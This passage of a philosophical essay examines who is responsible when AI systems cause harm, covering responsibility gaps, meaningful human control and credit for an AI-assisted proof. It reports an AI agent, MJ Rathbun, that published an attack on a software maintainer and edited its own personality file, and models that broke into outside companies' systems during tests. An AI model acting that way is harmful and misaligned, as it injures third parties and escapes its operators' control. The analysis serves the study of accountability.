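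If the operator ordered the attack, it was the operator's intentional act under any of the models. The choice of model matters only if the AI agent wrote the post undirected. In that case delegation fits better than the other models, because answering maintainers was part of the task and the operator had told the AI agent to answer without checking first. The attack broke the file's rule against being an asshole, but that rule is very vague, and the same file encouraged a fight. The attack was not an extension of the operator's own conduct in any useful sense, since the operator didn't know about it. The operator and the AI agent were not a group agent either, because they had no procedure for forming a common view of Shambaugh or anything else.

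Nyholm's questions also point to the operator, who set the goals and could have stopped the AI agent at any time. It is harder to say who understood how the agent worked. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company knew everything the agent was doing.

The operator's conduct after publication is easier to judge. When the AI agent reported that its post had drawn criticism, the operator wrote only "you should act more professional" and left the agent running for six days, so it isn't obvious that the operator would have refused permission if asked. Once the agent had reported the criticism, the operator knew about the post and could have taken it down, and therefore let the harm continue. Blame for that does not depend on who wrote the text, but the operator largely avoided accountability by staying anonymous.

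### Can contributions be too entangled to separate?

Mukherjee and Chang argue that modern AI systems have "fluid agency" because their behaviour is partly random, depends on the history of the interaction and adapts to the user. In their example, a scholar asks an AI for research reports. She has often mentioned comparative constitutional law, so the AI starts to include foreign court decisions without being asked. She reads them and adjusts her next request. After many rounds, nobody can reliably say which elements of the report came from her and which from the AI. Mukherjee and Chang call this "unmappability" and think it makes attribution break down. They argue that even a perfect log would not help, because it would record who typed what but not where an idea came from.

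Shambaugh thought the operator and the AI agent had most likely both written the file that shaped MJ Rathbun's personality, with the operator writing several lines and the agent adding to them. Some lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes, and others read like AI text. The default version of the file invited the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared.

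When contributions are entangled in this way, we can't divide the outcome into shares (apportionment), but we can usually still identify who or what contributed to it (attribution). Nobody can say how much of a field's area is due to its length and how much to its width, but both contribute to it. Similarly, the operator contributed to the attack by launching the AI agent, telling it to answer for itself and leaving it running, regardless of who wrote the line about standing down. Who wrote that line does affect *how much* blame the operator deserves, since an operator who wrote it had more reason to expect a quarrel than one who never saw it.

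Copyright law has more trouble when human and machine contributions are entangled, because it protects only what a human created. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the US Copyright Office could register the author's text and her arrangement of the pages and exclude the AI-generated pictures. But it refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image made with 624 rounds of prompts, because the human and machine contributions were inseparable. Mukherjee and Chang would give ownership to the human who orchestrated the work, and would replace the search for causes in accident cases with strict or no-fault liability. Both proposals remove the need to work out each party's share, but someone must still identify the orchestrator or the business concerned.

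They point out that users and machines adapt to each other, which creates one real difficulty for attribution. If a person's preferences were settled beforehand, we can reasonably ask whether she would have refused a particular means. If fifty rounds of suggestions have changed what she finds acceptable, that question may have no definite answer. It is then unclear whether she intended the result or merely went along with it, though she still took part in producing it.

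### Credit for the Riemann proof

People also argue about who should get the credit when work with a machine goes well. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof", he wrote in a note (quoted in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof*, 2026). He also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026), which suggests that Claude was more than a junior partner.

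*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) describes three competing practices. OpenAI signs mathematical papers as a company, as the group model would suggest. Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Silicon Reckoner reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers disagrees with the declaration and thinks a sufficiently autonomous AI should be able to count as an author. Silicon Reckoner's later post *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the declaration's rule as a political position, without claiming that it follows from the concept of an author.

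Most publishers exclude AI authors on the grounds that a machine cannot take responsibility for a paper, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) likewise defines the author as the person who can answer for the text. This is a good reason to put a human name on most papers, because readers need somebody to vouch for the contents. The reason is weaker for the Riemann proof, which came as computer code that the Lean proof checker can verify line by line, so its correctness does not depend on Alpöge's word. Vouching for a proof is also different from finding it, so an author list that names only the people who can answer for a result may reveal little about who achieved it.

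Anthropic reports that in an earlier case, Claude was asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis and failed to settle it, but found a related result as an unintended by-product. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined it, and they can answer for that examination. But nobody had set the result as a goal, so they would get little credit for it under a model that credits humans for setting goals.

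Credit also requires more of a person than blame does. Suppose Ana is reading her phone when a child runs into the road. If the lorry fails to brake and kills the child, she may deserve blame, because watching was her job and she could have braked. If the lorry brakes by itself and the child lives, she deserves no praise, although she did the same thing in both cases.

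## The responsibility gap and the case against it

If Ana was reading her phone when she could have seen the stationary car, she deserves at least some of the blame for the crash. Suppose instead that she was watching the road, that a van hid the car until the warning sounded, and that the manufacturer had tested its software as carefully as anyone could ask. Some philosophers think that a death caused by a machine's error in these circumstances calls for blame that nobody deserves, and they call this mismatch a responsibility gap. Others deny that such gaps exist.

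### Matthias's argument

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary machines. A manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and in relying on it she takes over control from the manufacturer, and responsibility along with it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because exploding is not among the things a candle's user expects to deal with. Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement. His argument comes to this:

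1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control over, or foresight of, the particular things that a learning machine does.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Most of Matthias's article defends premise 2. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program and correct it. The trainer of a neural network supplies examples, and the network adjusts its own connections, but nobody can read those connections as a list of rules. Some machines also keep learning by trial and error after delivery, so mistakes are part of how they work. In one of his examples, a self-adjusting lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting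 times will eventually fall to the minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. A supervisor can't always step in either, because the machine may have better information than she does or act too fast for her.

The conclusion amounts to a gap only if someone ought to be responsible for the harm. Matthias also describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and Matthias sees no problem with that, because society treats the loss as an accident and bears the cost. He says little about why someone ought to be responsible if a learning vehicle falls into the same hole, but not if the radio-controlled one does.

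Premise 2 is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns *particular* behaviour. Matthias considers the reply that we can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, but rejects it because a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors. We don't usually require such a guarantee before holding someone responsible. A brewer who knows that one bottle in a thousand will burst can't predict which customer it will cut, but nobody thinks this excuses him. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but several of his critics consider it the main one.

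Ana's lorry is a poor example of the kind of machine Matthias had in mind, because it changes only when the manufacturer updates it, and the manufacturer can test each version first. MJ Rathbun, the AI agent that attacked a software maintainer, is a closer example because it could edit its own personality file.

### Weapons and the wish to punish

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses an imagined case to show why we want somebody to be responsible. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has identified them correctly and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or to frighten other soldiers who are watching. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime.

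Sparrow then rules out the candidates. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and a system that learns will make choices they could not predict. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, like an artillery officer who knows that some shells land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but do not determine what it does.

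That leaves premise 3, which concerns the machine. Sparrow argues that we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and that damaging it or locking it up would not be punishment unless it suffered in a way that moved us. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. If a machine could suffer like that, we would have to mourn it as we mourn soldiers, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone. List is more open to a machine being a responsible moral agent. If he is right about some future system, the gap closes for that system because we could blame the system itself.

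Sparrow argues that a war is just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it. He holds that killing people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong.

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the claim that the officer is not responsible. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes too many choices of his own for his commander to control him but understands too little to be responsible. Yet an adult who gives a ten-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village is a clear candidate for blame. The child's choice of whom to shoot does little to excuse the adult, just as the child's carrying the gun does little to excuse the adult in Nyholm's bank robbery example. Sparrow could answer that the adult deserves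 blame for arming the child but not for each killing. Much of the later debate is about whether that distinction matters.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher separates compensation from punishment. Victims can get money without proving fault, either from an insurance fund or under strict liability, which makes a business pay even if it was careful. Punishment is harder to arrange because, Danaher argues, when people suffer harm they look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. He expects robots to cause more and more harm, but usually neither they nor their makers will deserve punishment, so the wish to punish will go unmet. He calls this a retribution gap, and his argument for it doesn't claim that anybody ought to be responsible.

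His evidence for the wish to punish comes partly from experiments by Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people fit punishment to the wrongdoer's blameworthiness, even when they say they favour deterrence. But he thinks people deserve punishment only if they acted with intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A large team of programmers rarely shows any of these, and small shares of blame spread across the team do not match the gravity of a death.

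Danaher concedes that when a robot causes harm and no person is to blame, nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries that people will still want to punish someone, and that they may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the courts, though he adds that opponents of retribution might welcome the chance to argue for something else. This prediction could be wrong. In a 2006 study that he cites, Kim and Hinds found that people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy, so people may want to punish the robot itself. That would not reassure Danaher, because a company could then design its robots to draw blame away from itself.

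### Responsibility for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but thinks that Matthias and Sparrow looked for control over the wrong thing. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in every relevantly similar situation, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and would not occur if she didn't. Suppose she sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular column. She did not control that outcome, because in some relevantly similar situations the weapon would have bombed something else or nothing. But she did control whether there was a weapon in the region that might bomb something, so she can be responsible for the risk.

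He supports this with the example of a killer who has two captives and uses a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but he is obviously responsible for the death.

The same reasoning applies to the people who sent out Ana's lorry. Suppose the company runs 1,000 lorries, and the manufacturer has told it that each will fail to detect a stationary car about once in a hundred years of driving. The company can then expect about ten misses a year. Nobody can predict which lorry will miss which car, and this is the foresight Matthias found lacking. But the managers chose a policy with about ten misses a year, and we can ask them why they chose it and what they did to make a miss less deadly.

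Defenders of the gap have two answers. The first is that the killer seems responsible largely because he wants somebody dead, and the managers don't. Himmelreich replies with a case in which the commander of a mountain rescue orders a dangerous attempt, and both the climber and a ranger die. The commander meant well and may have done nothing wrong, but still has to answer for taking the risk.

The other answer is harder to rebut. Himmelreich describes what the commander controls as the outcome that "some target is bombed or no target is bombed". Given that the weapon is deployed, this describes little more than sending it out. She did not control the particular deaths, and if sending the weapon out was reasonable, she deserves no blame for the risk either. The managers are in the same position if human drivers would have hit forty stationary cars a year instead of ten. They had a good reason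 to take the risk, so nobody is to blame for the death, which is what Matthias said.

The defenders are right about that, but they still have to explain what is missing. In a 2022 article, Peter Königs challenged them to say when exactly responsibility gaps arise and why anyone should worry about them. If the company took a worthwhile risk with proper care and compensates the family, the death seems to be an accident, much as it would be if a careful human driver had hit the car through bad luck. Sparrow's prisoners are different because even if the officer had an excellent reason for deploying the weapon, it was not a reason for killing them.

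Daniel Tigard also denies the gap, but on different grounds, which Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace to the philosopher Peter Strawson. Most people on both sides assume that others may hold someone responsible only if she already is responsible, because of abilities such as control. Strawson argued the reverse in 1962, that our practice of responding to one another with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude determines whether she is responsible. Tigard adds that this practice is flexible, since we can, for example, demand an explanation from someone without blaming her, and that it can adapt to new machines. Oimann and Tollon found no author who combined Strawson's view with a belief in responsibility gaps.

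A familiar objection to Strawson's view is that toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them. His followers usually answer that blame must also fit its target. But if a manager could not have foreseen a crash, it is hard to explain why blame would not fit the manager without appealing to foresight and control, which reintroduces Matthias's first premise.

### Too many people to question

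Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), rejects that premise for one kind of responsibility. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that this was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand an answer and he owes them one, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented it. Kiener calls this strict answerability. A person is strictly answerable for a harm if they caused it, or helped to cause it, and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

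His argument draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after we fail to act on it. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. A driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone. Once he has hit someone, answering to the family is part of the next best thing he can do.

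With an automated vehicle, many people meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol designed software that speeds up when the road looks clear but sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds each of them answerable for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people contribute. He excuses only those whose contribution had no effect, such as the designer of a backup system that would also have failed but never had to run.

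On this account, Ana is answerable even if the van hid the car, because she switched on the driving system and was supposed to guard against collisions. The engineers, testers and managers are answerable too. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsible people where others see a gap. This abundance is also a problem, because nobody can question them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unfair.

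Defenders of the gap will say that being answerable is not the same as deserving blame. Kiener asks them what blame would add once everyone involved has answered properly, given that we can still blame anyone whose answer reveals a fault. This is a good reply in the lorry case. The software misread a car, so the answers leave out no reason for the death. The reply works less well for Sparrow's prisoners. Every engineer and officer could explain their own part to the relatives, but none of them would have had the reason on which the weapon acted. The relatives might also find it little better than silence to hear a hundred people say they did their best.

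### Is the idea of a gap coherent?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define such a gap as a situation in which an artificial agent, such as an autonomous machine or a company, has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. It must therefore be possible to blame someone, so the two parts of the definition cannot both be true.

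A defender of the responsibility gap can question the principle that people have a reason to do something only if they can do it. A man whose benefactor has died seems to have a reason to thank her, though he can't. An easier reply is to avoid the definition that the incoherence argument targets. Sparrow needs only a rule against using weapons whose killings nobody can be responsible for, and the idea of such a weapon isn't contradictory. Danaher's retribution gap is between the retribution people want and what anybody deserves, so he can agree that blame isn't fitting. The incoherence argument therefore defeats one definition but not the main arguments.

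Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive about why people see gaps so readily. Sometimes nobody is to blame because the harm was an accident, and sometimes somebody is to blame indirectly. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he is to blame for getting into it. Someone who sabotages another person's brakes is to blame for a crash that happens miles away. Designers, manufacturers and regulators can be indirectly to blame for what a machine does, and people overlook them because they are nowhere near the scene.

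People also tend to imagine a human in the machine's place and ask how much blame that person would deserve, as both Sparrow and List do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest comparing the machine to a young child instead, since we don't think somebody has to take the blame for a young child's mistakes.

They would rather talk about control gaps. A control gap exists when a person or machine falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. They define moral control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A lorry only needs to behave as if it had this ability, for instance by stopping for people. The test for a gap is whether the driver or machine exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver does, but a careful driver briefly dazzled by the sun does not. A lorry that misses too many stationary cars has a control gap before it has hit any of them, and the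 people who design, make and regulate such lorries have a duty to close it. The remedies they propose include meaningful human control and safety engineering.

This lets engineers look for a control gap before anyone dies. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also say that if nobody is to blame for an accident, the risk behind it was acceptable, which doesn't follow. A flaw that no reasonable test would have found could make a lorry far too dangerous, and nobody would be to blame for the resulting control gap, at least until the flaw was discovered. This may be as close as a lorry can come to the gap Matthias described, and it would not last long, because the manufacturer would know about the flaw after the first crash or two.

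### Taking responsibility

Someone who does not already bear responsibility might be able to take it. The philosopher David Enoch argues that Williams's lorry driver is not responsible just after the accident, but that he can and should make himself responsible by an act of will. Kiener has similarly proposed that when autonomous weapons cause harm, suitably placed people could become responsible for it by declaring that they are. The obvious objection is that declaring oneself responsible does not make it true. Kiener now replies that those people were strictly answerable all along. By stepping forward, one of them allows the victims to single her out, so it is no longer unfair to question her alone.

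A mother whose son breaks a neighbour's window apologises and pays for the glass, even if she has brought him up well. Philosophers call this vicarious responsibility, because she takes responsibility for what somebody else did. In the 2022 paper *Mind the Gap*, Trystan Goetze argues that software developers have a bond with the systems they build, comparable to the mother's with her son, that exists before anyone declares it. He calls this bond moral entanglement, and argues that developers should take responsibility for the harm their systems do even when they are not at fault.

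Sparrow used parents to make the opposite point, but the children in his example had left home. A manufacturer that still sends Ana's lorry new software every month is more like the mother in Goetze's example than the parents in Sparrow's.

Neither proposal can make anyone blameworthy. A chief executive who volunteers to take responsibility can apologise, explain and pay, but volunteering does not make her guilty. How much this matters depends on which kind of responsibility was missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguished gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, meaning people's readiness to prevent harm. A volunteer can help to fill all of these gaps except the one in culpability.

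She also has to take responsibility voluntarily. If the haulage company made Ana sign a statement accepting responsibility for whatever the lorry did, she would be signing to keep her job. Her signature would help make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame for a system she barely controlled.

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, in their 2024 article *Find the Gap*, argue that the debate has focused too much on control and knowledge. Research in cognitive science suggests that people control and understand their own behaviour less well than they suppose, but we hold each other responsible anyway. One explanation is that doing so makes us better at acting responsibly. A driver who has to face a grieving family will probably drive more carefully afterwards. This works because the driver is vulnerable too, since the family's anger can hurt him. Vallor and Vierkant locate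 the gap in the lack of this mutual vulnerability between people and AI systems, which can hurt people who cannot hurt them back.

One could say the same of a lorry with bad brakes, and nobody finds a responsibility gap there. But an ordinary lorry has a driver whom the family can face. As a machine takes over more of the driver's work, the family loses the one person on the other side who could be hurt, and the company that remains can lose money but can't feel ashamed. This explains why a family might still feel wronged after a company has compensated them in full, but it doesn't show that somebody is to blame.

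### Many hands, and Ana's case

The responsibility gap is often confused with "the problem of many hands", which the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex computer systems make this problem worse, because people expect an account of what went wrong and responsibility is harder to assign. In a case of many hands, at least one person is blameworthy but nobody can tell who, so better records and a determined investigator can solve the problem. In a responsibility gap, nobody is blameworthy, and better records and investigation would only confirm that.

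What Ana's case shows depends on what an inquiry finds:

| Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ana was on her phone and could have seen the car in time | Ana is to blame |
| The manufacturer knew that the software missed far too many cars and sold it anyway | A control gap, with the manufacturer to blame |
| Someone suppressed a damning test report, but nobody can tell who | Many hands |
| Ana was watching, a van hid the car, and the software had a low failure rate that everyone knew about | An accident for which many people must answer, and perhaps a retribution gap |
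| Ana was watching, a van hid the car, and the software had a dangerous flaw that no reasonable test would have found | A control gap with nobody to blame |

Only the last of these is a serious candidate for a responsibility gap, and even there Königs could ask what makes it worse than an undetectable crack in an axle. But in the case we started with, somebody designed a system whose warning can come too late to act on, and somebody at the company decided that a driver who gets such a warning was an adequate safeguard. Unless they had a good excuse, they are indirectly to blame, and investigators should interview them before concluding that nobody is to blame.

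### AI agents

Work on AI agents from 2025 and 2026 has raised the same questions. Chai and Railton's hypothetical vehicle, which crashes although no human seems to be at fault, belongs in one of the last two rows of the table. Penalising the AI agent, as they suggest, might prevent another crash, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants someone to blame.

Mukherjee and Chang describe a scholar whose ideas have become inseparable from her AI system's. This looks like a problem of many hands, one of them a machine, but on their account better records would not help show who contributed what. The scholar is still answerable in Kiener's sense if the report does harm she should have guarded against, since he doesn't make answerability depend on the size of anyone's share. Mukherjee and Chang's no-fault liability would settle who pays, which Danaher already considered the easier part of the problem.

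The real incidents look less like responsibility gaps than the imaginary ones do. When Anthropic's models broke into outside companies' systems, nobody intended the break-ins or was steering the models at the time, so Matthias's description seems to fit. But people had earlier misconfigured the tests, given vague instructions and made a training decision that Anthropic now regards as a mistake. Whether any of this deserves blame depends on what those people knew, but there are many human decisions to examine. In the case of MJ Rathbun, the operator was the obvious person to question, and the public lacked only their name.

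What people can foresee also changes. Before Anthropic published its reports, a tester might honestly have said that she never expected a model to attack a real company during an exercise. Anyone who runs such a test now has to expect it, even though nobody can predict how the next model will do it. If people can be blamed for a *kind* of harm they could have foreseen, each published incident leaves fewer people with the excuse that Matthias's argument depends on.

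## What makes human control meaningful

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks name meaningful human control as one way to close a control gap. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. The word "meaningful" is needed because a human can be present, and even have an effect, without being in control in any sense that matters. For example, an operator who just presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she makes no decisions and lacks the information to make them.

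### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the *human* moral reasons relevant in the circumstances".
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or praise her for those effects.

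Both conditions adapt Fischer and Ravizza's theory, on which a person controls an action if her way of deciding responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street may know that he ought to help and still be unable to go out, so his way of deciding doesn't respond well enough to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. To make a way of deciding her own, a person must believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her because of this. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made that way of deciding her own, and she can't avoid responsibility by blaming the coin.

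Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then count machines as part of how people decide and act, much as Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his memory. They adapt responsiveness to reasons into a condition called tracking, which applies to the software, the sensors and the people together, and they adapt ownership into a condition called tracing. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the person who acts is also the person who owns the way of deciding, but with a machine the owner may be an engineer who has never met the driver.

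Tracking also borrows from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a person would believe if the facts were different. For Ana's lorry, the test would run:

1. If there were a stationary car ahead, the system would register one.
2. If there were no stationary car ahead, the system would not register one.

For human control to be meaningful, a system must respond both to the relevant facts and to people's reasons, so if their reasons for braking changed, its behaviour would have to change too. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the presence of snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It gave the right answers, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A self-driving lorry that recognised cars by their shadows would fail the requirement in the same way, even if it had not yet driven on a cloudy day. Software that works by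 probabilities can meet the requirement if it is reliable enough for its purpose, so a single missed car doesn't prove that a lorry fails to meet it.

### Ana's lorry, with and without Ana

To apply tracking, we first decide which reasons are relevant. The obvious one here is that the lorry should not kill anybody. We then ask in which situations the lorry and Ana together would act on it. Ana needs about 63 metres to react and stop, which the lorry covers in just under three seconds. If she is watching a clear road, she sees the stationary car long before that and brakes. The pair then responds to the reason, although the software alone does not. If a van hides the car or she is reading her phone, the pair fails. A warning three seconds before impact would have let her stop with about three metres to spare, if she needed only one second to react. Whether the lorry meets the tracking condition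 therefore depends on how often the software misses a car, how early it warns her, and how often she is looking when the software fails.

To see how tracing can fail, suppose the manufacturer's engineers know that a warning can come just two seconds before impact, but think the driver is responsible for whatever happens on the road. Ana knows that people will blame her for a crash, but believes the lorry will always give her time to act. Tracing requires one person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility, and here nobody does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version of this case involving programmers and commanders, and conclude that the system is outside meaningful human control.

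Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own definition makes this conclusion less secure. It requires only that somebody be "in the position to understand", and the engineers could easily have worked out that a dead man's family would blame them. That may be enough to make blaming them fair. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to prevent harm, by ensuring that somebody is able and motivated to act in time, and an engineer who could have realised that she was responsible, but didn't, won't act. Prevention requires actual understanding and also authority, which the definition leaves out. An engineer who understood everything but couldn't delay the software's release would satisfy the definition without being able to prevent the harm.

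A supervisor has a duty to check, before she starts, whether the system will let her do her job. Van den Hoven gives the example of a pilot, who should make sure that he won't be locked into a situation where he can't avoid a collision. But no pilot can inspect everything, so designers have a duty to make the check possible. Ana could not have discovered the two-second warning by looking around the cab. If the manufacturer didn't tell her about it, responsibility traces back to the manufacturer.

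If Ana were not in the cab and nothing else changed, the lorry would stop responding properly in exactly those situations where she would have braked in time. The crash with the van would still have happened, only at a higher speed.

Suppose the company then confines the empty lorry to a lane closed to all other traffic, a kind of change Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest for vehicles that can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. The company also appoints a safety manager who has studied the test results, accepts that she will have to answer for any crash and can take the whole fleet off the road. This lorry can meet both conditions with nobody at the wheel, while the original lorry, with a misinformed Ana on board, may meet neither.

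Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If the company deliberately programmed its lorries to intimidate slower drivers, it could still have meaningful control over them, provided they did so reliably. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war can likewise have meaningful control over it. This is the right result because it is clear whom to blame in both cases.

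### Vehicles that switch between human and automated driving

By an ordinary engineering standard, a driver controls a car if it does what she tells it to. A car that drives itself but hands back control as soon as she touches the pedals would easily meet this standard. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think the standard is too low because it covers only what they call proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now. People also have distal reasons, such as a plan to get home safely, which are more general and usually further from the action in time. Laws and social norms are even more distal than such plans.

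Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the distinction to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path. The car was responsive to the driver's proximal reasons, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it wasn't responsive enough to his broader intention to arrive alive, because it didn't detect the lorry, and it didn't slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings to stay alert. They conclude that more automation can give people more control if it makes the vehicle respond better to what they want overall.

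*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) offers an illustrative rule for which reasons a vehicle should respond to. The vehicle ignores any proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then follows the most proximal reason that remains. In one example, Lucy chooses to drive home by hand, and the car lets her until it detects a wreck in her path that she hasn't noticed and steers around it. In another, John sees the same wreck and wants to drive past without helping. His car disables the pedals and pulls over, because a legal duty to help is more distal than his wish to get home.

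The rule's weakness is that the vehicle determines whether two reasons conflict. The software in Ana's lorry registered the lane as clear, so it would have detected no conflict between driving on and arriving safely. If it had detected an obstacle that wasn't there, it might have steered into the next lane against her will. Giving distal reasons priority makes sense only where the machine is better than the driver at recognising when they apply.

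### Whose reasons count

Ana may want to stop and rest while her employer wants the load delivered by noon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the system respond to human reasons, and leave whose reasons are relevant to a further moral judgement. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a lorry and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful control. The account's defenders accept this. Engineers can't settle whether a vehicle should put its owner's wishes above the safety of others, and they shouldn't do so by accident, so a theory that requires someone to decide is useful.

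The disagreement extends to ordinary traffic. For example, a vehicle that crosses a solid white line to give a cyclist more room breaks one rule for the sake of something more important. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) argues that tracking is a suitable basis for guidelines on such ambiguous situations in routine driving.

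Veluwenkamp proposes that systems should track the reasons people really have, rather than whatever motivates them. This would allow a car to refuse an order to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, yet it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. One solution is to fix the car's moral limits in advance. For instance, it might leave the road only in an emergency and never judge a passenger's choice of destination.

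Veluwenkamp also noticed that some reasons belong to nobody in particular. The person in the stationary car gives Ana, the engineers and everyone else a reason to want the lorry to stop. If the lorry responds to that reason, we still can't tell which of them controls it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that people's roles tie such reasons to them. Everyone has reason to want students to do well, but a supervisor has a special duty to her own students. This works where somebody has a clear role. A simpler reply is that tracking doesn't have to identify the responsible person, because tracing does that.

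### When reasons leave the choice open

Even if everyone agrees on which reasons count, those reasons may not settle what to do. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the matter, and usually it wouldn't.

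Kozlovski argues that this is a problem for tracking, because a system that has identified every relevant reason may still have no best option. He imagines software that advises an officer on how to deal with a mutiny. The software could give each consideration a number and calculate an answer, but the precision would be fake because justice and expedience have no common unit. He thinks the ranking of proximal and distal reasons has the same fault. This criticism is unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who rank reasons without measuring them, but a ranking doesn't help when two reasons are equally distal.

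Tracing is also harder to achieve if it relies on people being able to explain what a system did. Suppose software recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, and gives the first patient's age as the reason when the doctor asks why. Age is a reason to choose the first patient, but there were also good reasons to choose the second, so it doesn't explain the choice between them. The doctor can't justify the decision to the second patient's family by repeating that reason.

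One reply is that tracking doesn't require a single right answer. A system that always chooses an acceptable option, and would stop choosing it if it became unacceptable, is responding to reasons. Kozlovski himself allows that knowing the system didn't act on bad reasons may be enough to decide whether someone deserves blame. He also mentions ways to choose among the acceptable options. Designers could adopt one precise version of a vague standard, or the person in charge could commit to one option, which on Ruth Chang's theory gives her a new reason to choose it. The software could also decline to make a recommendation, though it would be of little use if it did so often.

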